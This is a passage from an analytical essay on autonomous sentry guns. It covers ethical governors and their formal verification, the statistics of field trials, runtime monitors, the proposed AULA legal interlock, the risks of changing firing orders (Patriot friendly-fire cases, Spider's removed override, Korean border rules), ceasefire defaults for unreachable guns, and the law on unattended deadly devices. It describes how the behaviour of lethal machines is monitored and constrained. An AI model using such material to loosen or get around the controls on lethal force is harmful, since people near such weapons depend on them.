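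A governor is most useful for constraints that don't depend on recognising people. It can stop a gun from firing toward the road, outside its permitted hours, or in bursts of more than five rounds, however the camera software has classified the target.

### A robot, two "humans" and a hole

A set of small experiments shows how far a proof about a governor can be from the results in practice. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) describes a governor, built by Winfield's team, that predicts the outcome of each possible action. A small wheeled robot had to reach a target while other robots, standing in for humans, headed for a hole. Each outcome scored 0 if it was safe, 4 for a collision and 10 for falling into the hole. If every action was equally safe for the humans, the robot carried on towards its target. Otherwise, it chose the action least dangerous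 for them, even if that meant getting in someone's way.

With one "human" in danger, the robot intercepted it every time. With two, it saved both in 9% of runs, only one in about 49%, and neither in about 42%.

Dennis and her co-authors rebuilt the scenario in software so that a model checker could check all of it. Because the checker needs a finite number of states, they shrank the world to a grid of 25 squares with a hole in the middle. They could not prove that no human ever fell in, because the hole sometimes lay between the robot and the person it had to reach. They did prove the narrower claim that if the robot believed a human was in danger and believed it had a safe path to that human, it would never come to believe that the human had fallen in.

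The results in the grid differed sharply from those on the floor. One human never fell in, while the other did in about 72% of cases. Dennis and colleagues attributed the difference mainly to the crude grid, in which the robot could cross the whole world in one move.

They also tested the governor on its own, without an environment. They gave it four possible actions, each with any combination of four bad outcomes, which makes 16⁴ = 65,536 cases. In every case, it chose an action that put a human in the hole only if all the other actions would too. This is strong evidence about the governor's priorities, but a similar governor on real robots still lost both humans about 40% of the time. The researchers say such a system is limited by the simulator it uses to predict outcomes.

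### What 3,000 clean trials prove

The orders have to be tested with real people on real ground to find out whether they do what the commander wants. In a field trial, volunteers cross the strip in front of an unloaded gun, and evaluators record each time the gun would have fired and whether it should have.

Field trials are slow, and Luckcuck notes that they can be dangerous early in development. He cites a study in which a rough simulation reproduced 32 of the 33 bugs found in a robot's field test. This is a good reason to simulate first, but it doesn't show that simulation can replace field trials. The study counted only bugs that the field test had found, and simulated bystanders, such as shepherds, do only what a programmer has thought of.

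Suppose a gun goes through 3,000 independent trials without a single wrongful engagement. Let p be the chance of one in any given encounter. The chance of a clean record is then (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.001

or about 1 in 1,000. This is the 95% upper bound: if the true rate were any higher, so long a clean record would turn up less than one time in twenty. The quick way to get it is to divide 3 by the number of trials.

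At a post with 1,000 encounters a year, an error rate of 1 in 1,000 means an average of one wrongful engagement a year. The gun may be much better than that, but the trials can't show it. A gun that shoots the wrong person once every two years on average has about a 22% chance of getting through all 3,000 trials without a mistake.

| Clean trials | 95% upper bound | Wrongful engagements this allows at 1,000 encounters a year |
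|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10 a year |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 a year |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in ten years |

One mistake in the 3,000 trials would raise the upper bound on the error rate to about 1 in 630. An army that fixed the fault would need 3,000 new trials without a mistake to restore the old bound, because the earlier trials tested the gun before the fix.

This assumes that the trials are independent and resemble what happens at the post. If twenty soldiers each walk across the same field 150 times on dry evenings, they produce 3,000 trials, but their clothes, their gait and the weather hardly vary. A large total can also include few trials of rare cases. If volunteers pretended to surrender in 30 of the 3,000 trials and the gun never fired at them, the upper bound on the rate at which it fires on people surrendering is still 9.5%.

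### Why the results don't carry over to another rule

Trial results apply only to the order the gun was tested under, because the order determines what counts as a mistake. For example, if the 3,000 trials tested the gun in warning mode and it warned all 40 harmless volunteers, who were carrying sticks, hoes and umbrellas, each of those warnings would be correct, because the order was to warn everyone.

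If the gun had been ordered to fire on anyone who carried a long object and kept coming, it might have shot some of those 40 people. The trial records wouldn't show how many. The gun would have played the same recording whether or not the software mistook a hoe for a rifle, so nobody had a reason to note such mistakes.

If the evaluators kept the sensor data, they could run it through the new settings. This takes little effort and is well worth doing, but it works only until the old and new orders would make the gun act differently. For example, if the gun would fire a warning shot only under the new orders, a person hearing it would run or drop flat, but the recording shows them still walking.

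The mix of people who approach the gun may also change. An army usually allows a gun to fire because it expects more attackers, and attackers will study the gun to learn what makes it hold fire. The volunteers had no reason to do this.

### Checks after the gun is posted

Once a gun is in service, the most basic check is a log. Luckcuck mentions a proposal for an "ethical black box", which would record a robot's sensor readings and internal state so that investigators could review its decisions after a failure. The internal state matters because the same act can have different causes. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) compares a car that speeds because it has the wrong speed limit with one that speeds to avoid an accident. Likewise, a gun may have shot someone because it misread a staff or because somebody had shortened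 the timer, and each cause would need a different remedy.

The log should include the settings in force, the software version and whatever the operator pressed. It also needs to record when the gun held fire. If the gun held fire because an enemy patrol lay down in front of it, there would be no shot to investigate.

A runtime monitor is a small program that compares events with the specification while the gun is running. For the warning rule, it only has to track how long ago the recording played to a particular person and whether the gun is about to fire at them. If the monitor can block the shot, it is in effect a governor. Otherwise, it can only report the fault after the first breach.

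Monitors can also check whether the assumptions behind a proof or a trial still hold. Sogokon and colleagues describe a proposal to write assumptions about the surroundings into the specification as a kind of contract. If the trials covered visibility down to 150 metres, a monitor could switch the gun to watch mode when fog reduces visibility to 80 metres.

Checking is hardest when the software is updated. Nallur points out that a typing error could have reversed the ethical priorities coded into one robot. A model checker can re-examine each new version of the decision software fairly easily, but new recognition software makes earlier field trials poor evidence. Frontline Robotics, the Ukrainian turret maker, says it changes its products up to 20 times a month. If each change needed 3,000 new trials, the company would have to run up to 60,000 a month. Armies will therefore have to decide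 which changes are small enough to skip the trials. The maker will usually know the most about this, but it will also have the least interest in a delay.

### Orders in a form that hardware can enforce

All these checks depend on the gun running the same rules that somebody reviewed. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, November 2026) proposes a way to guarantee this, called the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA). AULA is meant for all kinds of AI systems, mostly in business and government, but it has a section on defence.

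Under AULA, an armed force would register each autonomous system, along with the rules of engagement, commander's intent and mission plan that apply to it. A planner would write the plan as an ordinary operation order and pair paragraphs in it with coded rules. Each rule would state a condition, what the rule permits or forbids, and any notice it requires. A legal officer would review the documents, and the commander's approval would seal them cryptographically so that any later change would be detectable.

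A component called the legal interlock compares every proposed act with the coded rules and returns one of three verdicts: allow, deny or refer to a named person. On a physical machine, some of the rules sit on a dedicated chip, which keeps enforcing them when the radio link is down. If the link stays down, the machine's authority lapses at preset limits of time and area. The plan can require separate approval from a commander and a legal officer for chosen types of engagement. The system records each verdict and the version of the rules it applied. An unauthorised software update is grounds for withdrawing the machine's authority.

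If a sentry gun's firing current ran through the chip, changing the main software could not turn a gun that only warns into one that kills.

This is still a design. The only military example Blycha and colleagues work through is a fictional exercise in which a search-and-rescue drone flies over mountains with four rules on its chip and two more on a server. They leave lethal weapons to a later paper. They call their statements about preventing failures "design claims" that still need a formal specification and an analysis of how an attacker might defeat the system. They haven't yet reported how much delay the interlock adds, which would matter for a gun that shoots at drones. A simulation comparing AI agents with and without AULA is under way, with results still to come.

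Even a perfect interlock would not solve the hardest problems. Blycha and colleagues say that judgments of distinction and proportionality remain with the commander and the legal officer. The interlock can confirm that the sensors reported a long object and that the rules allow fire at people carrying one. It would still allow the shot at the shepherd, though it would record who had approved the rule.

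They also concede that the system depends on how well the orders are drafted. In the Sanremo handbook's sample message, the text authorised one rule and the list below it authorised another. AULA would seal both versions together unless the legal officer spotted the difference. Whoever translates ROE into machine-readable form therefore needs a way to check the translation.

Fisher and colleagues wrote in 2020 that nobody could yet turn written standards into specifications that checking tools accept. Luckcuck describes a partial remedy called FRET. Engineers write requirements in a restricted form of English, and the tool converts them into temporal logic. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* suggests also translating the checked properties back into ordinary language for people without training in logic. Language models can draft translations in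 both directions, which probably makes drafting quick and leaves most of the work in checking the results.

More ambitiously, a language model could apply the ROE itself, interpreting the order and assessing the scene. AULA sensibly allows learned components to narrow a system's authority or refer a case to a person, but never to allow something that the coded rules forbid. On a sentry gun, a model under this restriction could stop the shot if the figure with the long object seemed to be following a sheep. If the model missed the sheep, the coded rules would still apply, and the shepherd would be no worse off than without the model, as long as nobody had loosened those rules because the model was there.

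## What happens when the orders change

Every check on a sentry gun applies to one set of orders, and armies seldom keep the same orders for long. Before the end of November, the officer at the border post might switch the gun to automatic fire for a bad week and then back, move a line on its map, and accept new software from the maker. Each of these is an order change, which is any change to a gun's firing mode, target profile, area, hours or task after the army has posted the gun.

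### What can change, and who would notice

| What changes | Example at the post | Who is likely to notice | What earlier tests no longer cover | Can anyone undo it in time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firing mode | From warning to automatic fire | The operator, if the screen shows the mode | Whether the gun would shoot the right people | In seconds, while the link works |
| Target profile | Staff delete the "long object" condition | The operator, from extra requests; in automatic mode, perhaps nobody | How often it flags harmless people | In minutes, if someone saved the old profile |
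| Area | The line moves north to the far bank | Farmers and patrols, if someone tells them | Sensor performance on the new ground | On the gun, yes; people may use the wrong line for days |
| Hours | Firing starts at 16:00, not 18:00 | Whoever usually crosses then | Daylight and afternoon traffic | In minutes |
| Declared enemies | The government declares a militia hostile | Lawyers and newspaper readers | Any trial in which the enemy wore uniform | Slowly; every unit has to hear of it |
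| Software | The maker sends new recognition software | The maker | Most of the field trials | Only if the old version still runs |
| Whole task | A gun posted to deter smugglers must stop an assault | Nearly everyone | Nearly everything except the hardware | Rarely; people have planned around it |

The shepherd would notice very little of this, because the gun and its mount look the same. If the gun only played a recording last week, she has good reason to expect a recording this week.

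The soldiers may not notice either. At a post where 1,000 people approach in a year, someone arrives about every nine hours, but the software in the earlier example flags only about ten harmless people a year. If an officer left the gun in automatic mode by mistake, five weeks might pass before it shot one of them. Someone could find the mistake in that time, but everyone might also have stopped looking by then.

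The effect of an order can change without anyone editing it. Suppose an officer permits firing from 18:00 to 06:00 local time, and in September a technician converts those hours to universal time, which the gun runs on. When the clocks go back in October, the firing hours start at 17:00 local time. A farmer who walks home at 17:30 is now within them, and the log shows no change because nobody touched a setting.

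Software can spread one mistake to every gun on the border. CNAS's *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, treats this as a basic difference between machines and soldiers. Soldiers make mistakes too, but thousands of them are very unlikely to make the same mistake in the same way, while a fleet of identical weapons could do just that. (An enemy who gained access to the settings could also make any of the changes in the table.)

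### Loosening and tightening

Loosening an order allows the gun to fire in more situations, and tightening it allows fire in fewer. The difference matters most when a message is late. Suppose headquarters sends a change at noon and it reaches the gun at six. If the change loosened the order, the gun did not fire for those six hours in cases where headquarters wanted it to, though soldiers nearby could still defend themselves. If the change tightened the order, the gun was still set during those hours to shoot people headquarters had decided to spare.

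An order to restrict fire can also be late because nobody issues it promptly. In December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea; both crew members ejected and survived. *Five minutes of chaos* (Marine Corps Times, 2025) describes a call of "Stop shooting at us" over a voice circuit, after which word spread that this might be friendly fire. According to the Navy's investigation, the officer in charge of the watch gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement.

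It makes sense to let an order that only restricts firing take effect as soon as it arrives, but to hold one that loosens the rules until someone at the post has read it back. To tell which kind of change they are making, the staff can list every situation in which the gun may fire before and after it. If the new list includes any situation missing from the old one, they should treat the change as a loosening, even if it also removes others. Moving the firing hours from 18:00–06:00 to 17:00–05:00 keeps the total at twelve hours, but it counts as a loosening because the gun may now kill someone between 17:00 and 18:00.

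The border order allows fire in only one combination of its eight conditions. Each deleted condition doubles that number, even though the deletion looks small. Deleting the "long object" condition makes it two, and also deleting the check for a friendly beacon makes it four.

Even tightening the rules can be dangerous if people misunderstand how the change works. The US Army added a safety step to its Patriot missile batteries in March 2003, and within eleven days the step seems to have contributed to the death of an American pilot.

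### Patriot and the British Tornado

Patriot's task had changed gradually, long before the invasion of Iraq. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) is an insider's history by an Army psychologist who had worked on the system for more than 35 years. Patriot's engineers adapted the logic of its automatic mode from Safeguard, a defence against nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where friendly aircraft were unlikely to be flying. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it instructed crews not to use that mode. In 1991, crews switched it on against Iraqi Scud missiles, which came too fast for people to handle each shot. The results looked good at the time, and the Army came to rely on the mode.

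On the night of 22 March 2003, two RAF Tornados were flying back to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. As one began its descent, at nearly 18,000 feet, a Patriot missile hit it and killed both crew members. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the RAF's inquiry.

The battery was there to protect ground troops from ballistic missiles, but its rules of engagement also let it defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. Its computer classified the descending Tornado as an anti-radiation missile heading straight for the battery. The crew sent an electronic challenge through the identification friend or foe (IFF) system and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

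The inquiry found that two of the causes were changes to orders that nobody made or that didn't arrive. The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they covered the many types available around the world. The inquiry thought they should have been much tighter, based on the known threat from Iraq. The army had moved the system to a new place but kept its old target profile.

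The battery also lacked the codes for an unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft were using. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, and it could reach its battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry believed this might have made it harder to get the codes. The codes might not have saved the Tornado, though, because its IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit instruments didn't show. There is no firm evidence that it answered any challenge during the flight.

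US Central Command, which ran the war, found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within their rules of engagement, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The RAF inquiry agreed that the crew had followed the rules, but listed those rules among the causes. CNAS explains that the battery was in a mode that required human approval, and that the operator accepted the computer's identification and approved the shot.

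The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, reviewed the whole campaign. Patriot units engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, or more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. With about 60 Patriot units operating, even a very rare error was likely to hit a friendly aircraft. The board described the operating procedure as largely automatic, with crews trained to trust the software. That procedure would have suited a heavy missile attack, but it was poorly suited to airspace filled with friendly aircraft. The board wanted operators to have more control.

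The errors were foreseeable because a series of operational tests had shown that Patriot's software could misclassify what it was tracking, according to Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*. The Army never fully fixed the problem, and it did not incorporate the test results into the crews' training or procedures.

### "Bring your launchers to ready"

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a second look before any battery fired. As Hawley tells it, they left the batteries in automatic mode but had them put their launchers on standby. A battery would then fire by itself only when three things were true together:

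automatic mode on AND hostile missile on the radar AND launcher ready

If the first two conditions were already met, making a launcher ready would now fire a missile, even though the step sounded like preparation.

On 2 April two Navy F/A-18s were passing near Karbala, in central Iraq, on the way back to their carrier. According to Central Command's summary of the investigation, described in the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), a Patriot battery reported an incoming Iraqi missile to the command centre. Seconds later, a battery closer to the front reported it too, and concluded that it and the troops it was defending were the target. The matching reports made everyone more confident that a missile was coming.

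The tactical director at the command centre then gave the order, "Bring your launchers to ready." In Hawley's account, the director only wanted to prepare, and either did not know the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure. Two missiles launched and killed Lieutenant Nathan White.

Hawley seems to be the only public source for those words and for the automatic mode. He is a good source because his team read documents from the official inquiries, but he published this version fourteen years after the event. Central Command's summary fits his account fairly well. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* quotes passages from the summary in which the centre ordered the battery "to launch status", two missiles launched, and somebody violated the procedures for obtaining that status. The quoted passages mention no separate order to fire. The Washington Post wrote that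 the centre ordered the launch, but that may just be a reporter's shorthand.

But according to the same summary, the centre's staff had to launch a missile quickly, which suggests they meant to fire. The order to make the launchers ready probably did set off the missiles. Hawley is the only source for the claim that the director didn't yet want them launched.

The sources also differ on what the radars detected. According to Central Command, the crews mistook the aircraft for a missile. Hawley writes that radar interference had created a track where there was nothing, and that when the interceptor switched on its own seeker, it detected the F/A-18 instead of a missile.

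An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for failing to stop the engagement after launch, but Central Command punished nobody. Hawley considered the recommendation unfair and a clear case of hindsight.

The next change severely tightened the orders. The Air Force, which controlled the Patriot units, barred them from firing, even in self-defence, unless it approved the particular shot. Ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for that, so the rule effectively took Patriot out of the war. No more Iraqi missiles came, so the rule was never tested.

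### An option the Army removed

In the 2000s the US Army developed Spider, a munition that soldiers place by hand, as an alternative to anti-personnel landmines. Each unit has several small grenade launchers pointing in different directions and throws out tripwires. When someone touches a wire, the unit signals a remote operator, who decides whether to fire.

The original design also had a "battlefield override", which let an operator set the tripwire to detonate the grenade directly. Spider would then work like a landmine, going off whether a raider or a child touched the wire.

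The military reason for the override was that an operator facing a large attack might not have time to deal with each signal, and the munitions would be useless if the operator died. Opponents of landmines replied that a weapon with such a switch is still a landmine, even if its owner promises not to use it as one. The Army eventually dropped the override, and the Spider it fielded is supposed to fire only on an operator's command.

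DoDAAM lets its customers choose how the Super aEgis II fires, but Spider operators no longer have that kind of choice. A tired officer can't select a mode that has been removed from the weapon, and a frightened government would need engineers and some months to restore it. The drawback is that operators also can't use the mode in the rare attack when it might save their position.

### Firing rules on the Korean border

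South Korea has rewritten its firing rules several times since 2010 as relations with the North changed, while much of the equipment along the border stayed where it was.

In November 2010 North Korean artillery shelled Yeonpyeong Island and killed four people. Many South Koreans thought the existing rules, which kept any response roughly proportional to the attack, had made the reply too weak. The government loosened them, and the new defence minister, Kim Kwan-jin, told front-line troops to act first and report afterwards.

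In September 2018, as relations improved, the two Koreas signed a military agreement that tightened the rules. On land, soldiers had to give two spoken warnings and then two rounds of warning shots before taking any stronger action. South Korea suspended the agreement in June 2024, after the North floated balloons full of rubbish across the border. Lee Jae-myung, who became president a year later, promised to restore it in stages. In late 2025 South Korean media reported that where two official maps disagreed about the border, troops had been told to use the more southerly line when judging whether a North Korean had crossed.

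Conscripts would have heard about the 2018 agreement on television, but somebody would have had to program it into a sentry gun. The SGR-A1's reported routine is a challenge, a wait for the code and then a choice of responses. It doesn't include the agreement's repeated warning followed by two rounds of warning shots, so changing numerical settings would not have been enough. The army hasn't said whether it reprogrammed its guns for each of these changes.

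Governments tend to loosen firing rules just after an attack, when the public is angry and nobody wants to wait while testers run 3,000 trials of the gun.

### Bomb robots in Dallas and San Francisco

The largest change in orders is reassignment, in which a machine gets a task that nobody reviewed it for. Two American police departments considered reassigning robots they had bought to handle bombs.

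In July 2016 a gunman in Dallas killed five police officers and then held out in a college building. After hours of failed negotiation, police fixed about half a kilogram of plastic explosive to the arm of a bomb-disposal robot, drove it to the other side of a wall near him, and set off the charge, killing him. It was probably the first time American police had killed someone with a robot. Chief David Brown said his officers had improvised the plan in 15 or 20 minutes.

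The robot was not autonomous, and officers controlled every step. Bomb squads use such robots to place explosive charges beside suspicious objects, so the hardware did roughly what its makers intended, except that the target was a man. There is a serious case for the decision, because he was still dangerous and more officers might have died in another approach on foot. A grand jury later declined to charge anyone. But Dallas had no rule about killing with robots to guide the chief, and 20 minutes was too little time to write a good one.

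San Francisco tried to set a rule in advance for when police robots could use force. A California law requires police to get approval for their policies on military-style equipment. During the drafting in 2022, a member of the city's Board of Supervisors added a sentence forbidding police to use robots as force against any person. The police struck it out and proposed letting robots kill when lives were in imminent danger and other options would not work. None of the department's robots carried a gun, but officers wanted to be able to attach explosives to them in an extreme case.

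The board approved this by eight votes to three on 29 November, after limiting the decision to use lethal force to a few senior officers. A week later, after protests, it reversed its approval by the same margin, banned the lethal use of robots for the time being and sent the question back to a committee.

San Francisco was able to reverse its rule because the city debated it before police had used a robot under it. In Dallas, the public debate began after police had used a robot to kill the man. A sentry gun is much easier to reassign than either department's robots were, because it is already loaded and aimed, and no one has to add explosives or improvise.

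### A ceasefire at midnight

Suppose fighting has resumed along the invented border, where twelve unmanned posts each have a sentry gun in automatic mode. The operators sit in a control room 20 kilometres back. At 22:00 headquarters learns that a ceasefire will begin at midnight and orders all twelve guns to hold fire. Eleven acknowledge the order, but the twelfth doesn't receive it because a shell cut its link at 20:00.

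At 00:40, four people carrying stretchers cross the ditch toward the sentry gun to collect their dead. One of the stretcher poles looks very much like a rifle.

What happens to them depends on a default that somebody chose months earlier.

If a sentry gun's cable is cut and it keeps following its last orders, it protects its stretch of border until a ceasefire begins at midnight, as its commander wanted. After midnight, it shoots a stretcher party. The other side sees the ceasefire broken within the hour, and headquarters may not know enough about the shooting to apologise. Repair crews also won't want to approach the gun to replace its cable. CNAS compares a weapon that no longer responds to commands to a mad guard dog, and notes that it can disrupt an army's operations without firing a shot.

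If the gun stops firing once its link has been down for ten minutes, the stretcher party hears a recorded warning and lives. But the gun also can't fire on anyone else after 20:10. If the enemy had cut the link on purpose, they could have come through at 20:15. Once they learned how the default worked, they could have disabled any gun on the border by cutting its cable.

Under the remaining option, permission to fire expires at a set hour unless an operator renews it. Say that each renewal lasts T hours, that operators renew every T hours, and that the link fails at a random point in between. If the ceasefire begins x hours after the failure, the chance that the gun still has permission to fire is

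1 − x/T, or zero if x is greater than T.

Here x is four hours. The chance is zero with renewals every four hours or less, one in three with renewals every six hours, and two in three with renewals every twelve. Frequent renewals protect the stretcher party, but they also leave the post undefended sooner, because the gun can fire for an average of only T/2 hours after losing its link.

| Default | 20:00 to midnight, fighting still on | After midnight |
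|---|---|---|
| Carry on | Gun defends the post | Gun fires on the stretcher party |
| Stop firing | Post open from 20:10 | Nobody dies |
| Expire, renewed every 6 hours | Gun defends the post for 3 hours on average | One chance in three that it fires |

Headquarters could do better if it knew that talks were under way. In the afternoon, while all the links worked, it could make every gun's permission to fire expire at midnight. If the talks failed, it could renew permission for the eleven guns it could still reach, leaving only the twelfth gun's stretch of border undefended.

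US policy, as quoted by Work, requires an autonomous weapon to finish its engagements within the time its commander and operator intended, or else to stop or ask an operator before continuing. Someone still has to decide what that time is.

People who lose contact with their commanders can also keep fighting too long. Hiroo Onoda, a Japanese officer, fought on the Philippine island of Lubang until 1974 because he thought every leaflet announcing the end of the war was a trick. He and his companions killed a number of islanders. He surrendered only when his former commander flew in and read him new orders. Most soldiers in his position would have realized much sooner that the fighting was over, because the shooting had stopped or because they saw people with stretchers walking slowly across a field.

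When soldiers are stationed behind the gun, the best default is to stop firing, because they can defend themselves and the gun can keep playing its warning. At an unmanned post, it seems better for the orders to expire after a short interval, based on how quickly they might change. Continuing under the existing orders is defensible for a gun that shoots only at missiles or drones, provided the area is clear of friendly aircraft.

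### Safeguards, and what soldiers say against them

**Named authority.** The simplest safeguard is to let only a named officer loosen a gun's orders. The military objection is that this officer will be asleep, out of contact or far from the danger, and the Air Force's control of Patriot after the second shootdown shows that the objection is sound. An army can partly meet it by letting anyone on duty tighten the orders, while only the named officer can loosen them. A nervous private could then disarm the post, though someone on duty would be awake to notice.

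Requiring a second person's approval would stop one officer from switching a gun to automatic fire out of anger or by pressing the wrong key, but it may be impractical on a night shift of three. The second person also doesn't always provide an independent check. At Karbala, two batteries and a command centre made the same mistake, and each took the others' agreement as confirmation. The person approving the change needs a separate source of information, even if it's only a telephone call to the village.

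An order that loosens the rules of engagement could expire after a day or a week unless someone renews it. Commanders dislike this because a robot may stop firing in the middle of an attack. Staff may also start renewing every order routinely without reading it. Requiring a new written reason each time would discourage this, though probably not for long.

If every change to a gun's orders needs new trials, an army can't react to an enemy who changes tactics in an afternoon. It could instead prepare several complete sets of orders in peacetime and test each of them, as Aegis crews do with their packages of doctrine. Switching between tested sets takes a minute. For a change that isn't in any set, the army would have to wait for trials or leave the gun in a mode where a person approves each shot. The Patriot batteries, for example, could have gone to Iraq with criteria already narrowed to Iraqi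 missiles.

**Handover briefings.** Army guards have to show that they understand their orders before they take up a post, and the same should apply to anyone who takes over a gun's console. Soldiers object that a battle doesn't stop for briefings, but a good display can inform the operator without a pause. CNAS recounts that at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a repair tag covered the light that would have shown a closed valve, and the operators took eight minutes to discover that the valve was closed. A console at the Patriot command centre that displayed "automatic: READY WILL FIRE" might have saved a life without delaying the crew.

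Each change should leave a record of the old setting, the new one, who made the change and why. Armies worry that an enemy will capture such records and that lawyers will read them. Crews may also report fewer mistakes if a report can lead to a reprimand. Deveraux suggests a formal database of mishaps, modelled on the one for aviation safety. Its lessons would go to the people who design the weapons and train the crews. Patriot's testers had found the misclassification problem years before the war, but crews in Kuwait and Iraq were still being taught to trust the screen.

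## Who may authorise a machine to kill

An officer can loosen a sentry gun's rules of engagement only as far as the officer's own authority to use force allows. That authority depends on whether the country is at war, which treaties it has joined and, for American forces, a Pentagon directive that the President has ordered the department to update. These rules were written mostly with other weapons in mind, so lawyers have to work out how they apply to sentry guns.

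### War and peace at the same fence

In armed conflict, soldiers may kill enemy fighters without showing that each one is dangerous at that moment, as long as they respect distinction and proportionality. The rule of precautions also requires whoever plans or decides on an attack to check the target, choose weapons and methods that spare civilians, and call off the attack if the target turns out to be protected.

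Proportionality is seldom the deciding issue at the border post, because the gun fires at one person with nobody else nearby. Precautions matter a great deal, because nobody can call off an attack when the gun is in automatic mode and the operator is asleep.

Lawyers disagree about when the attack begins. If each burst is an attack, the check on the target has to happen just before the gun fires. If the attack begins when the officer selects automatic mode, the officer's checks on 2 November have to cover everyone who arrives until the 30th. It is hard to see how anyone could check a target four weeks before they arrive. The second reading is easier to defend if automatic mode is on for only an hour during an assault, when the officer knows roughly who is coming.

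In peacetime, the rules for police apply, even if soldiers guard the border. The UN's 1990 Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms allow officers to shoot at a person to stop an imminent threat of death or serious injury, and in a few similar cases that also involve danger to life. Officers may shoot only if less extreme means are insufficient, and may intentionally kill only when this is strictly unavoidable to protect life. They should normally give a clear warning and enough time to obey it. Crossing a border without permission does not threaten anyone's life, so it does not by itself justify shooting. The principles are not a treaty, but courts use them to interpret the right to life, which several treaties protect.

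None of the eight conditions in the border order mentions a threat to anyone's life. In peacetime, shooting people on those grounds alone would be unlawful even if a soldier fired instead of the gun.

A ceasefire makes it harder to tell which rules apply, because it suspends the fighting without necessarily ending the conflict. Lawyers still argue about the legal state of the two Koreas, which have had an armistice since 1953 but no peace treaty. An army in doubt can safely follow the peacetime rules until fighting resumes, since these also let soldiers defend themselves. A person has to make that decision for a sentry robot. Otherwise, the robot will keep identifying targets from a profile that was lawful against a declared enemy, even after the legal ground for shooting them has gone.

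### A shotgun in an empty farmhouse

American courts dealt with unattended guns long before such guns had software. Bertha and Edward Briney owned an empty farmhouse in Iowa that thieves had been breaking into for about ten years. The Brineys boarded up the windows and put up no-trespassing signs. In June 1967 they tied a 20-gauge shotgun to an iron bed and ran a wire from the trigger to the bedroom door, with no sign to warn of the gun. Edward Briney first aimed it at stomach height, then lowered it at his wife's suggestion to hit an intruder's legs.

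A month later Marvin Katko came looking for old bottles and jars. He opened the bedroom door, and the shot tore away much of his right leg above the ankle. Katko pleaded guilty to a minor theft charge and paid a $50 fine. He also sued, and a jury awarded him $30,000.

Iowa's Supreme Court upheld the award in *Katko v. Briney* (1971) on the principle that an owner may not do with a mechanical device what he has no right to do in person. Edward Briney could not lawfully have shot a man for taking jars if he had been sitting in the bedroom himself, so he could not leave a shotgun to do it. According to the legal treatise from which the court took this principle, a warning sign would not have helped, because announcing an unlawful shot does not make it lawful.

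The principle might allow a trap to shoot an intruder whom its owner could lawfully have shot in person, such as a murderer opening Briney's door. California's Supreme Court rejected a defence of that kind in *People v. Ceballos* (1974), a criminal case in which a pistol that a man had rigged to his garage doors shot a 16-year-old in the face. The court reasoned that a person who is present may realise that deadly force isn't necessary, but deadly devices are "without mercy or discretion".

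Neither ruling binds an army, because both come from state courts and concern private owners protecting property. Unlike a shotgun tied to a bed, a sentry gun can also warn an intruder, wait, or call an operator, so its maker could fairly claim that it has a little discretion. The Iowa principle is still a good test for an officer drafting orders, who can ask whether a guard at the fence could lawfully shoot the person, knowing only what the gun's sensors detect. The guard could not lawfully shoot the shepherd with the staff, in peace or in war.

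From the early 1970s until 1984, East Germany fixed tens of thousands of spring guns, called SM-70s, to its fence facing West Germany in peacetime. A person who disturbed the wire set off a charge that sprayed steel fragments along the fence. After reunification, German courts convicted several former leaders over the deaths of people who had tried to cross, and sentenced Heinz Kessler, a former defence minister, to seven and a half years in prison. Kessler and two of the others complained to the European Court of Human Rights that East German law had permitted the border regime. In *Streletz, Kessler and Krenz v. Germany* (2001), the court ruled against them because a state practice that so flagrantly violated the right to life could not shield them from punishment.

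An official who authorises a gun to kill people for crossing a line in peacetime personally risks prosecution. Kessler still faced that risk after the order, the fence and the East German state were gone.

### Legal review of a new weapon, and of a changed one

Before an army writes orders for a gun, its government is supposed to check whether the army can use it lawfully. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires a government that studies, develops, buys or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". South Korea and Russia have joined the protocol. The United States and Israel have not, but the Pentagon's own policy requires legal reviews.

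The reviewers look at what the weapon is for, how it works and how it performed in tests. They ask whether a treaty bans it outright, whether it causes needless suffering, and whether soldiers can aim it at a particular military target and limit its effects. They consider the weapon's normal or expected use and don't have to foresee every possible misuse.

Lawyers reviewing a rifle can easily answer the question about aiming, because a soldier chooses whom to shoot. When a sentry gun is in automatic mode, software does part of the soldier's job. The main danger lies there, so the lawyers have to review the target profile as well as the barrel and ammunition. They also need error rates for people like those who will actually approach the gun.

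The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, published a guide to these reviews in 2006. Under the guide, governments should review an existing weapon again when they modify it in a way that alters its function, and also when they modify a weapon that has already passed review. Fitting a new barrel of the same pattern does not alter a gun's function, but enabling automatic fire on a gun that previously only played a recording plainly does.

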